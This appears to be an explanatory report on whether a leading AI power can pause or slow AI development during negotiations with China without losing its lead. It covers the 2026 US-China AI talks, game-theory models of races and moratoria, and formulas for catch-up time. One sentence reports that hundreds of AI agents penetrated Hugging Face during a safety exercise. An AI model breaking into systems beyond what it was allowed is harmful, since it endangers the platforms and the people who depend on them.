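# Whether a leading AI power can slow down to negotiate without losing its lead

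## The choice a leading AI power faces when it wants an agreement

A state that leads in artificial intelligence (AI) may want an international agreement about it, such as a promise by each side not to build systems that nobody can control. Diplomats need months just to settle who will meet and on what subject, and arms control treaties have often taken years to negotiate. Meanwhile, AI developers release markedly better systems every few months. So the leading state has to decide early what its own developers will do during the negotiations.

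If a leading AI power's developers stop work during negotiations, their rivals abroad will keep going, and by the time an agreement is ready to sign, the country may have no lead left and little to offer in exchange for the other side's signature. If its developers continue at full speed, the other government has reason to suspect that the talks are meant to keep it quiet while the lead grows, and it will push its own developers harder.

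The United States and China are the current example. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, a New York think tank, told a panel that the United States has the advantage but that China is close enough to believe it can catch up. He said this complicates any talks on AI cooperation, according to VOA (Voice of America, the US government's international broadcaster). Presumably, a government that expects to catch up soon has little reason to sign an agreement now that would keep it in second place.

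### Leads, and how to count them

The leader is the state whose developers have the most capable AI systems, and the follower is a state whose developers are behind but advancing. Private companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build the American systems, so "the leader stops" is shorthand for a government getting its companies to stop. The frontier means the most capable AI systems at a given time, and it moves whenever somebody builds a better one.

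People measure the distance between leader and follower in two ways and often mix them up. The capability gap is the difference between their best systems at one moment. The raw lead is how many months ago the leader first reached the follower's current capability. In an invented example, an American company has a system in April that solves 45 of a set of 100 hard problems. A Chinese company also reaches 45 in December, when the best American system solves 60. The capability gap is then 15 problems, and the raw lead is eight months.

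A leader that is thinking of stopping also needs to know the catch-up time, which is how many months the follower would need to draw level if the leader stopped today. In the example, the Chinese company has to get from 45 to 60. The American company took eight months to do this, but the Chinese company may take longer or shorter. If it is short of compute, meaning the chips, data centres and electricity that developers use to build and run AI systems, it might need 14 months. But it also knows that 60 can be reached and may be able to copy how, in which case five months might be enough. A raw lead of eight months is compatible with both, and nobody can observe the catch-up time directly while the leader is still moving.

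The catch-up time matters a great deal if the leader halts during talks. Suppose the talks last a year and the leader halts on the first day. If the follower needs 14 months to catch up, the leader still has a small lead when the parties sign. A follower that needs only five months catches up before the talks are half done and, unless it stops too, pulls ahead over the remaining seven months.

Slowing down is also a matter of degree. A pause halts the development of more capable systems, though safety research and the sale of existing systems may continue. Pacing is milder, with developers still advancing but more slowly than they could. For example, a company is pacing if it could finish its next system in June but takes until September.

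### Four courses

The boldest course is for the leader to halt its own developers first, with no promise from the follower, and then invite the follower to do the same. This would be hard to mistake for a bluff, but the follower can start catching up that same day. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of the US House of Representatives, comes closest to this position today. In late November 2026 she urged Congress to "pause advanced AI development with urgency" and to ban artificial superintelligence, as VOA reported in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Her proposal only loosely fits, because she was writing about American companies and American law, and in the lines that VOA quoted she neither made the halt depend on China nor offered it as an opening move in a negotiation.

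People in the field usually use "superintelligence" to mean AI that far exceeds humans at nearly everything. The Trump administration uses "super intelligence", or SI, as its name for AI in general, so an American official who speaks of an agreement on SI may be referring to ordinary software.

A leader can also slow down without stopping, letting the follower gain some ground and trying to resume full speed before its margin is gone. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued in September 2026 for pacing the frontier. The leader gives up less this way than with a full stop, so the other side may be less impressed. The leader also has to know its margin, and the invented figures above suggest that a government could misjudge it badly if it relied on the raw lead.

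Alternatively, the leader can offer to halt on the day the follower halts and to start again if the follower cheats. This option appeals because the leader loses nothing if the follower refuses. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian research group, want a mutual halt that binds every country at once by treaty. But a mutual halt requires each government to be able to find out, in time to react, what the other's developers are doing.

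The remaining option is to keep advancing while negotiating, as the US government is doing. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the US side in the AI talks, said on 20 November 2026 that US laboratories needed to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He saw no conflict with the two presidents' new agreement on military AI because he considered it unrelated to competition. On 16 November, three days before the presidents met, the Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in data centres abroad where Chinese customers can rent computing power. The administration was therefore trying to extend the US lead in the same week as the talks.

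A government may combine these courses or move from one to another. It could, for instance, advance at full speed while its diplomats work out the terms of a mutual halt. Whether it can stop or slow down without losing its lead depends mostly on the catch-up time and on how long talks last. The talks of 2026 offer some evidence on how long such talks take.

### Where the talks between the United States and China stand

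The two governments have not agreed to any slowdown. By 5 December 2026 they had a dialogue, a channel for reporting incidents and an oral understanding about military decisions, but none of these limits how capable a system either country's developers may build, or how quickly.

The United States and China started from almost nothing. Their last official talks on AI were in Geneva in May 2024, under President Biden. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026), Xiao Qian, deputy director of a security studies centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, called it remarkable that the two leading AI powers had then gone more than two years without any.

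President Trump visited President Xi Jinping in Beijing from 13 to 15 May. Four days later, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun confirmed that the two had agreed to hold an intergovernmental dialogue on AI (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described its purpose more narrowly, speaking of a "protocol" on best practices to keep AI models away from nonstate actors (quoted in Brookings, *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, 2026). Rivals can discuss this comfortably, because neither government loses ground in the AI race by keeping models away from terrorists or criminals. Bessent counted the AI protocols among the visit's three most important achievements, alongside trade and investment (aisafetychina, *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*).

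It then took four months to hold a meeting, in Washington in September. On 4 September, *Exclusive-US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue* (Chen, 2026) reported plans for the first official talks devoted exclusively to AI since Trump returned to office. The delegations instead discussed AI during consultations on economic and trade issues, according to Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), which described the exchanges as candid, in-depth and constructive.

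Xi came to Washington that same week. Late on 25 September the White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on AI's risks and benefits, with the next meeting due by November, and a channel for the two governments to alert each other to AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that some people had likened the channel to the Cold War "red telephone", but that it was unclear which incidents would count or what each side would have to tell the other. A few hours before the announcement, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, had written that the presidents finished without a formal AI agreement. That judgement largely holds, because the announcement set up meetings and a means of contact but no rules. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) also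 reported no major breakthroughs, though analysts valued the working groups as a way to keep disputes from escalating.

Even the channel would take a lot of work to set up. Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge, told VOA that each government must first require its own large AI companies to report serious incidents. The two governments must then agree on a threshold for notifying each other, and they would probably need technical staff to do this. His example of a likely trigger was an autonomous AI agent, a program that carries out tasks by itself, breaking into websites in either country. Something similar happened in July, when nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI models penetrated Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, during a safety exercise. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, expected the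 two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. Such a channel would help after an incident but would not change how fast developers work.

McGuire thought the limited results of September might already be close to the most the relationship could support. Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

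Expectations were a little higher before the next meeting, which Trump and Xi held in Shenzhen on 19 November, around the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping them under human judgement. The result he announced the day after the meeting concerned the use of AI in war.

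It is hard to say exactly what the presidents agreed, because no written statement from the talks includes it. Bessent described it once as requiring that humans always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and once as requiring that "no major military operation" begin without a human being involved. The second wording leaves room for machines to make many smaller decisions alone. Udinmwen (2026) observed in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the understanding would work. The Chinese account was broader and vaguer. Xi told Trump that the two countries should together ensure that AI "remains under human control", according to the Xinhua wording repeated in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

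Trump's remarks suggest something more, though it is not clear what. In Shenzhen he spoke well of safety measures "at least on a minimal basis", but when a reporter asked what those would be, he said he and Xi had not discussed definitions, according to the Czech news site iDNES.cz. Back in Washington on 20 November, he announced that he and Xi would do "some joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), an NPR report, calls this a new move for a president who had insisted regulation would help China, and adds that he gave no details of content, timing or application. He had also told the Shenzhen summit that the United States opposes any "globalist regulation" that would control or stifle the technology.

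Trump and Xi also held a joint meeting with the Russian president, Vladimir Putin, in Shenzhen. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) lists the topics of their joint statement as United Nations reform, nuclear risk reduction, energy supplies and international courts, but not AI. The article also gives an idea of how quickly to expect agreements. In September the Chinese government disclosed that the US and Chinese militaries were preparing a memorandum on preventing accidents, a modest and familiar kind of document. Two months later it was still unfinished, partly because officials within the US administration disagreed.

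The latest American step is domestic. On 3 December 2026, officials met six companies that have signed the administration's voluntary AI accord, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December to monitor model safety and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. These commitments cover how the companies oversee their models but do not limit how fast they build them.

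Trump and Xi expect to meet for the fourth time this year at the G20 summit in the Miami area on 14 and 15 December. Trump confirmed on 5 December that Xi would come. His remarks, as reported in Interfax's *Cи Цзиньпин примет участие в G20 во Флориде* (2026), mention his respect for Xi and how well they understand each other, but not AI. The joint AI guardrails still have no text or date.

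## Why a leader would agree to stop at all

Bessent's case for keeping the American lead makes sense if the main danger comes from Chinese AI systems. A leader has a reason to stop only if its own progress is also dangerous and a halt on both sides would reduce that danger enough to make up for whatever the leader gives away. Several researchers have tried to work out when this is true using game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. They disagree, mostly because they make different assumptions about the risk and about what happens to the lead under an agreement.

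### Four outcomes

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, has two governments each choose between pausing and advancing. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, builds their payoffs from a few quantities:

- Y is what a country gets from surviving, whoever leads in AI.
- Z is the extra value of strategic control, roughly the power over other countries that would come with the strongest AI.
- s is the country's share of that control if both race.
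- p0, p1 and p2 are the probabilities of catastrophe, such as AI that nobody can control, when neither country advances, when one does and when both do. A catastrophe destroys Y and Z.
- c is the cost of advancing, and d is the smaller cost of pausing.

The payoffs are then:

- both pause: (1 − p0)(Y + sZ) − d
- unanswered breakout, where one country advances secretly and the other stays paused: (1 − p1)(Y + Z) − c
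- contested race: (1 − p2)(Y + sZ) − c
- waiting while the rival advances: (1 − p1)Y − d

In his example, Gan sets Y at 1, Z at 4 and s at one half. The catastrophe probabilities are 10%, 20% and 40%, and the costs are 0.8 for advancing and 0.2 for pausing. If both pause, each country gets 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 = 2.5. The table gives the leader's payoff first.

| | Follower pauses | Follower advances |
|---|---|---|
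| Leader pauses | 2.5, 2.5 | 0.6, 3.2 |
| Leader advances | 3.2, 0.6 | 1.0, 1.0 |

If the follower pauses, the leader gets 3.2 by advancing and 2.5 by pausing. If the follower advances, the leader gets 1.0 by advancing and 0.6 by pausing. So the leader does better by advancing whatever the follower does, and the same goes for the follower. If neither can check on the other, both advance and end up with 1.0 each, although both would have preferred the 2.5 each they would get if both paused. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

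Each country's payoff is 1.5 higher under mutual restraint than in a race, which is its reason to want an agreement. Of that gain, 0.9 comes from a lower risk of catastrophe and 0.6 from saved development costs. Neither country would give up more than 1.5 to pay for inspections, which could make cheating unattractive if they worked quickly enough.

Gan calls his inputs illustrative and says that no evidence guides the values of Y and Z. He also assumes that governments weigh gains and losses by their averages, without giving extra weight to the worst case, and that they decide once rather than renegotiate.

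### When the leader expects to win the race

Gan's example assumes each side would get half of the control in a race, which is generous to a follower. A government that believes it is well ahead would expect more than half. The next few paragraphs use other values in Gan's formulas, so the figures are not his.

Suppose the leader expects 90% of control if both countries race, but only half under a deal that treats them as equals. At Gan's 40% risk of catastrophe, the race is worth 0.6 × 4.6 − 0.8, or 1.96, to the leader and the deal is worth 2.5, so the leader should take the deal. At a 20% risk, the race is worth 2.88 and the leader should refuse. The race and the deal are worth the same at a risk of about 28%. Two advisers who agree about everything else, including how far ahead their country is, could therefore give opposite advice if one puts the risk at 20% and the other at 40%.

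The leader's decision also depends on the terms of the deal. At a 40% risk, it would accept as little as 35% of control, but at a 20% risk it would want at least 61%. The follower would still gain from that deal, since by Gan's formulas the remaining 39% is worth 2.12 to it, against 0.32 from a race it expects to lose. In this model, the two countries' combined payoff is always higher under mutual restraint, so some division exists that both prefer. But governments can't divide strategic control the way they divide money, and the leader would have to trust that its larger share would last.

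Gan himself assumes that a country's share is the same under a deal as in a race, which fits a pause that freezes the capability gap. If the leader keeps nine tenths in both cases, the deal is worth 3.94 to it and the race 1.96, so it is no longer reluctant. The problem shifts to the follower, which gets only 1.06 from complying but 3.2 from breaking out if nobody responds. Preserving the lead therefore makes the leader easier to sign up but the follower harder to hold to its promise.

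Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, reach a similar point with a simpler model. They are mainly interested in secure processors, built into AI chips, that could prove to an outsider how somebody had used the chips. In an appendix they ask whether states would join and keep a treaty based on this technology. They set the value of the treaty to each side at 1 and the value of winning the race at some larger number, U. Losing and catastrophe both count as 0. A country prefers the treaty when

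U × (1 − probability of catastrophe) × probability of winning < 1.

Aarne and Petrie think it is reasonable to assume that U is at most 1.5 and the risk of catastrophe is at least 10%. Under those assumptions, a country already in the treaty would cheat only if it thought its chance of winning was above 74%. They apply the same condition to the decision to join, where the leader starts with better odds, and conclude that a leader with an 80% chance of winning may still join, given plausible values.

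At the minimum risk of 10%, a leader with an 80% chance of winning would narrowly refuse to stop if winning is worth 1.5 times as much to it as an agreement (U = 1.5). Racing would be worth 1.08 to it, compared with 1 for an agreement. It would agree if it put the risk above about 17%, or if winning were worth slightly less to it. If U is 2, it would agree only if it put the risk above 37.5%.

But Aarne and Petrie also point out that the treaty need not treat both sides equally, and that the follower could offer concessions to make it worth more to the leader. In the case above where the leader narrowly refuses, terms worth 8% more to it than equal treatment would be enough to change its decision. A cap on computing power that left the leader with more chips might be worth that much. The follower has plenty of reason to offer this, since a 20% chance of winning makes the race worth only 0.27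 to it.

The weakest assumption in Aarne and Petrie's formula is that losing the race is as bad as catastrophe. They acknowledge that states would probably rather be conquered by humans than destroyed by AI. If losing is bad but survivable, racing looks better than it does under the formula, especially to a government that thinks catastrophe is unlikely.

### Whether cheating would pay even if nobody noticed

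In Gan's table an unanswered breakout is the best result a country can get, but some writers disagree. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue that racing is very risky even for the winner. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most or all of the mental work that people do.) In their example each country gets 5 if neither races. If one races alone, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. Each country therefore does better by keeping the agreement if the other keeps it, but would still race if it expected the other to. Katzke and Futerman (2025), in *The Manhattan Trap*, make the same argument about superintelligence and call the situation a trust dilemma. In a trust dilemma, a leader needs confidence that the follower will also stop. In a prisoner's dilemma, it also needs some way to penalize cheating.

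The two pictures differ mainly in how dangerous they assume it would be for one country to develop very powerful AI with nobody close behind. In Gan's example, this lone breakout carries a 20% risk of catastrophe. If the risk were 34%, the payoff from breaking out would fall from 3.2 to 2.5, the same as for mutual restraint. Above 34%, the prisoner's dilemma becomes a trust dilemma. A lone breakout might be fairly safe, because the country could take its time, or it might be nearly as dangerous as a race, if the main problem is that nobody knows how to control such systems.

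Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, written for the American research organisation RAND, give a formula for when two rival countries can both hold back. In their model, two identical countries each choose a baseline or an accelerated programme, and exactly one of them develops AGI. The country that develops it receives A and the other receives B. If either accelerates, both lose c because of the added danger. A country that stays at the baseline while the other accelerates has a probability x, below one half, of developing AGI first. Accelerating while the rival stays at the baseline therefore raises a country's expected payoff by (0.5 − x)(A − B), before subtracting c. If this gain is larger than c, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If it is smaller, mutual caution is stable, provided that each expects it of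 the other.

For example, if accelerating alone raises a country's chance of being first from 50% to 70%, the expected gain is a fifth of the difference in value between first and second place. Cooperation can then hold if the shared danger would harm each country by more than that. In Abraham and colleagues' version with many rounds, cooperation is easier if cautious development brings large benefits along the way. Their baseline is a slower, more careful programme rather than a halt, so their result applies more directly to pacing than to a pause. They also assume that both governments see the same risks and rewards, which is a demanding assumption for the United States and China. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, also for RAND, Root (2026) similarly concludes that adding risks that build up over time could create conditions for cooperation.

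### Conditions for a moratorium

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, is the most direct attempt to show that self-interest could lead states to stop. It models a moratorium on superintelligence between a frontrunner and a laggard. Each state's choice depends on the capability gap, the advantage of winning, the uncertainty about whether and how anyone can build superintelligence, and the harm from losing control of it. In the model, racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe and pausing carries none. The paper measures the harm from losing control relative to the benefit of winning safely, which it sets at 1.

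Their formulas show how bad losing control must be for each state to switch from racing to pausing. If the winner gets everything, there is little uncertainty about the technology (0.1 on their scale), and the two states are level, each will pause if the other does once losing control is about 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. Between 1.6 and 8.9 times, mutual pausing and mutual racing are both stable, and which one happens depends on trust. Above 8.9, each would pause even if the other raced.

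A lead changes this a good deal. A leader with a 90% chance of winning when both sides make the same choice pauses even against a racing laggard once the cost passes about 1.0. The laggard keeps racing until the cost reaches about 3.7, because taking risks is its best chance of overtaking a careful leader. Between these values only the leader stops, a situation Roussel and colleagues call Subversion.

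Roussel and colleagues' model assumes that somebody still develops superintelligence after a mutual pause, but safely, and that the frontrunner keeps its 90% chance of being the one. The frontrunner therefore loses almost nothing by agreeing. Aarne and Petrie, by contrast, worry that the leader is the one that needs persuading. To agree for the reason the model gives, an actual leader would have to be fairly sure that its lead would survive the pause.

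Two changes make a moratorium easier. If the loser of the race still gets 30% of the winner's benefit, the minimum harm from losing control at which evenly matched rivals can pause together falls from 1.6 to about 0.8. Doubling the uncertainty about the technology has nearly the same effect, because neither side can then count on winning a sprint. Lowering the risk of racing from 15% to 5% makes a moratorium harder, raising that minimum to about 2.9. Roussel and colleagues assume, among other simplifications, that each state decides once, that both would suffer the same harm from losing control, and that a country acts as a single person would. The last assumption may not hold for an American president facing an election.

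### A leader that stops without a promise

A leader might also stop before the follower has agreed to anything. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that choose how fast to develop AI while safety methods improve at a steady, slower rate. When the more advanced firm gets ahead of what those methods can handle, a disaster could end both firms' profits. Fudenberg and Koh think the results might also apply to the United States and China.

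They find that the outcome depends on how dangerous a race is. In their model, g is the speed of safety progress, α is the rate at which a firm's profits grow with its own capability, and β is the rate at which they fall with its rival's. Lasting restraint cannot hold if the danger of racing is below (1 − g)(α − β), and a permanent race cannot hold if the danger is above (1 − g)α. Between those thresholds, either is possible. Faster progress on safety favours restraint. So does greater patience, because the worst dangers of a race come late.

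In one of their examples, from the middle range, a firm with a small lead slows to the speed of safety progress and lets the other firm catch up. If both then hold to that speed, they stay safe for good and the leader benefits from having slowed. If the rival keeps racing after it draws level, the leader has given up its lead for a short period of safety and earns 0.3396, compared with 0.3448 if it had raced from the start. That small difference is enough to keep a leader racing if it expects no restraint in return. In the model, each firm can see the other's progress and resume racing at any time. The leader also values being first only for the profit, whereas a government might see a tie with its main rival as a defeat.

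### What people believe about the risk

The estimates in these papers fall on both sides of the 28% threshold. Aarne and Petrie take 10% as a reasonable minimum for a race without coordination. They cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine learning researchers, in which the median respondent saw at least a 5% chance of outcomes as bad as human extinction. Roussel and colleagues settle on 15%, citing research in which between 38% and 51% of respondents gave such outcomes at least a 10% chance. Gan uses 75% for unrestrained development, a figure from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and also tries 25%. None of these figures is a measurement, and they describe slightly different events, since some cover only extinction and others any lasting loss of control.

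A higher estimate of a race's danger can make an agreement harder to keep. If a race is dangerous enough, a country that catches the other side cheating may prefer to stay paused rather than join in, so its threat to restart is not credible. With Gan's example figures, this happens once the risk of a race passes about 53%. When he uses the scenario's own risk, about 80% for a race between the two countries, the threat becomes credible only after about six months of safety research during the pause.

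It is harder to find out what governments believe. Roussel and colleagues argue that concern is rising, and cite the open letters of 2023, polls in which 61% of Americans saw AI as a risk to humanity, and the declaration that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park in Britain that November. Most of this evidence is from 2023 and 2024, and much of it concerns scientists and the public. An official who thinks the danger lies in the other country's systems, as Bessent's remarks suggest he does, would rate the risk of the American programme as low and see little reason to stop it.

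## How fast a lead shrinks when the leader stops or slows

An official who takes the risk seriously will still want to know how much of the lead stopping would use up. The usual answer is that the leader can slow down by as many months as it is ahead before rivals overtake it. Amodei takes this view in his September 2026 essay, where he writes that Chinese projects will pull ahead if American companies slow down by more than their lead. Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI policy at the research institute GovAI, quotes that passage in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* (2026) and adds that nobody in Washington had a clear answer to how large a lead would be enough.

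If the follower's progress doesn't depend on the leader, a country six months ahead can stop for six months before the follower catches up. But if the follower gets much of its progress from the leader, it will slow down as it gets closer, and the leader can stop for more than six months. Gan has calculated how much longer it can stop.

### Two sources of progress

Gan splits the follower's progress into two parts. The first is own research, which adds a points of capability each month whatever the leader does. The second is diffusion, meaning everything the follower gets from the leader through published ideas, copied outputs, stolen secrets or proven methods. Diffusion closes a fixed share of the capability gap each month. If G is the gap and d is that share (in the payoffs of the previous section, d stood for a cost), then

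follower's speed = a + d × G

Suppose d, the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month, is 0.13. Diffusion then brings the follower 13 points in a month when the gap is 100 points, but only 2.6 when the gap is 20, because less remains to copy. Once the follower draws level, it gains nothing from diffusion and can advance only through its own research.

*If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* (2026), an article in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, compares Chinese developers to a cyclist riding close behind another. The rider behind meets less wind and keeps pace with far less effort. The comparison also helps to explain why diffusion fades as the follower catches up, since a rider who pulls alongside loses the shelter. It doesn't fit a leader that stops completely, because a follower in AI can still copy what the leader has already built, while a stationary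 cyclist provides no shelter.

Copying the leader can at most bring a follower level with it. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, makes this point about developers with little compute in *keeping up with the gpts*. It lists three ways for them to get more out of their chips: developing better algorithms and data, replicating other developers' innovations, and training on the outputs of stronger models. Only the first gives them a chance of overtaking.

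A little evidence suggests that wide gaps close faster than narrow ones. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (2026), which covers 12 developers of large language models, finds that developers improve more in the categories where they trail most. A gap 10 points wider is associated with 4.8 points more improvement afterwards. But these are gaps between companies in particular skills, not between countries, and a company may close them by assigning its own researchers to its weak spots. The result is consistent with Gan's equation but doesn't provide a value for d.

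### After a halt

When the leader halts, the gap shrinks each month by the follower's whole speed, a + d × G. Finding out when it reaches zero takes one algebraic step. Add the constant a/d to the gap, and the sum shrinks by the same proportion in every month, like a radioactive substance. If G₀ is the gap at the moment of the halt, the gap after t months is

G(t) = (G₀ + a/d) × e^(−dt) − a/d

Setting this to zero gives the catch-up time:

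catch-up time = ln(1 + u) / d, where u = d × G₀ / a

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and u is the follower's rate of progress from diffusion divided by its rate from its own research when the leader halts.

To compare this with the raw lead, Gan assumes that the follower was keeping pace before the halt, so both sides were moving at a + d × G₀. The raw lead is then the gap divided by that speed, G₀ / (a + d × G₀) months. Dividing the catch-up time by the raw lead leaves only u:

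catch-up time / raw lead = (1 + u) × ln(1 + u) / u

Without diffusion, the ratio is 1 and the simple budget of months is correct. The ratio is about 1.4 when diffusion and own research contribute equally, 2 when diffusion contributes about 3.9 times as much as own research, and 3 when it contributes about 15.8 times as much.

The ratio never falls below 1. In the invented example near the start of this report, a Chinese company eight months behind might catch up in five months. It could do so only if it was already gaining on the American company before the halt or if its research sped up afterwards, because copying at a steady rate would not be enough.

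Gan takes his main example from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026), which estimates that the United States leads China by four to eight months and that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. Gan uses a raw lead of six months and a catch-up time of 12 months. The ratio of catch-up time to lead is then 2, so u is about 3.9 and d is ln(4.9)/12, or about 0.13.

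If we call the gap when the leader stops 100 points, the follower gains 3.4 points a month from its own research and 13.3 from diffusion. The total, 16.7 points a month, is also the leader's speed before it stops. The table compares this follower over a year-long halt with one that gains the same 16.7 points a month entirely from its own research.

| Months since the halt | Gap left | Follower's speed (points a month) | Gap left if the follower uses only its own research |
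|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 16.7 | 100 |
| 3 | 58.8 | 11.2 | 50 |
| 6 | 31.1 | 7.5 | 0 |
| 9 | 12.5 | 5.0 | follower 50 ahead |
| 12 | 0 | 3.4 | follower 100 ahead |

Before the halt, both followers are six months behind and improve at the same rate, but once the leader stops, the first takes a year to catch up and the second only half a year. Between these two cases, Gan keeps the lag at six months and varies how much of the follower's initial progress comes from diffusion. When that share falls from 81% to 41%, the catch-up time falls from 12 months to 7.6.

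The table also shows how easily a government could misread a halt while it is under way. The follower closes 41 points in the first three months but takes just as long to close the last 12.5. An adviser who assumed the early pace would continue would wrongly warn that the lead would be gone a little after month seven, and might persuade the president to call off the talks. With the second follower, the same adviser could make the opposite mistake by expecting its gains to slow when they don't.

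A leader can also try to lengthen the catch-up time before it stops. Restrictions on chips mainly reduce the follower's own speed, a, while better security and measures against distillation reduce the diffusion rate, d. In Gan's example, a 10% cut in either adds about 0.6 months. In the fuller version of his model, where compute grows, halving the diffusion rate lengthens the catch-up time only from 12 months to 14.9, and cutting the follower's own speed by a quarter lengthens it to 13.5. Halving diffusion does not add more because the follower relies mostly on its own research in the last few months.

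### Slowing instead of stopping

Now let the leader keep moving at a reduced speed, v. Each month the leader adds v to the gap and the follower takes away a + d × G. When the gap is wide, diffusion is strong and the gap shrinks. As it shrinks, diffusion weakens, until the two sides move at the same speed and the gap stays where it is. Gan's formula for this resting gap is

resting gap = (v − a) / d

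The resting gap is above zero whenever v is larger than a, so a leader that moves at least as fast as the follower's own research never loses first place. The speed of that research is the overtaking threshold. A leader that moves more slowly is eventually overtaken, unless it reaches some final goal first. In the example, own research accounts for 3.4 of the follower's 16.7 points a month, so the leader stays in front at about 20% of its earlier speed.

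But staying ahead doesn't guarantee much. The next table shows what share of the original gap the leader keeps at several speeds, and how long it could then stop before the follower caught up.

| Leader's speed, as a share of its earlier speed | Share of the gap kept in the long run | Halt it could then afford |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 12 months |
| 75% | 69% | 9.8 months |
| 50% | 37% | 6.8 months |
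| 25% | 6% | 1.6 months |
| 10% | none (the follower overtakes after about 16 months) | none |

A leader that slows to half speed keeps 37% of its gap permanently. The gap falls to 66% of its original size after six months and to half after a year, whereas a full halt would close it within that year. After a year of talks at half speed, the leader could still halt for about eight months if the talks turned serious.

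A leader that has slowed to a quarter of its earlier speed is still ahead, but if it then halted, the follower could pass it within seven weeks. A government in that position would have very little to bargain with and no room to misjudge the other side's progress.

Measuring the lead in months understates how much it has shrunk. The half-speed leader, whose gap has settled at 37% of its old size, still reached the follower's current level about four and a half months ago, because it has been advancing more slowly. Its lead in months has therefore shrunk by only a quarter.

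The same formula implies that a leader regains its lost ground after returning to full speed, because its resting gap is again the original gap. The budget of months leaves this recovery out. In the example, a six-month halt shrinks the gap to 31 points, but the gap is back to 69 six months after the restart and 86 after a year. The follower falls back because it had relied on diffusion from the leader, and it gets little of it when close behind.

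In an extreme case from Gan's fuller model, the leader waits for 36 months while the follower advances and passes it. The leader still gets first to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, at month 39.6, because its compute kept growing while it waited and the follower's own research is only 13% as fast as the leader's at full speed when the two have the same capability on the same date. But by the time the leader restarted, the follower would have had the better systems for about two years. Winning later would not reassure a government that fears what a rival could do with the better systems for even a few months.

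### What the figures rest on

The raw lead and the 12-month catch-up time in the example are inputs, both judgments by the AI Futures Project. Gan solved for the amount of diffusion that would make both true, so his result that 81% of the follower's initial progress comes from diffusion is implied by those judgments and not measured. (The simple version above, with constant speeds, gives 80%.) The model can be used to test the claim that China would need a year to catch up, because anyone who believes in a six-month lead and a one-year catch-up must also believe that about four fifths of Chinese progress comes from the leader. It can't be cited as evidence for the claim, since the year was assumed from the start.

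The results also depend on which part of the AI Futures Project's range is right. Suppose the catch-up time is 12 months. With a raw lead of four months, diffusion would account for 94% of the follower's progress, and the leader could slow to about 6% of its speed without losing first place. With a raw lead of eight months, diffusion would account for 58%, and the leader would need to keep about 42% of its speed. At half speed, it would keep 47% of its gap in the first case and only 14% in the second. So, for a given catch-up time, a leader with a larger raw lead has less room to slow down, because less of its follower's progress comes from diffusion.

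The formulas also treat a as constant, although compute is growing on both sides. In Gan's fuller version, compute doubles every six months. He assumes that quadrupling research compute only doubles the pace of progress, so each side's capacity for research doubles every year. At full speed, the leader spends half its compute on making its systems more capable. On those assumptions, it could cut this to about 0.86% and stay ahead. If it cut it to 0.5% and put a quarter of its compute into safety research, the follower would overtake it after about 20 months. Growing compute also gives each side less time to react to cheating during a mutual pause.

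The value of d can also change. The AI Futures Project thinks that American companies' security is far too weak to keep out a determined state, so if they race ahead, China could get each new capability soon after they reach it. If the companies improved their security while they paced, d would fall, and the United States might have a larger lead later than if it had raced. The formula's monthly percentage also doesn't describe the theft of a finished model well, because the thief closes most of the gap in a day.

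A leader can also learn from the follower. Gan's model leaves this out, but ChinaTalk notes that Chinese innovations, especially in efficiency, spill over to American developers. A leader that slows down would therefore be somewhat safer than the formulas suggest, at least as long as Chinese developers keep publishing.

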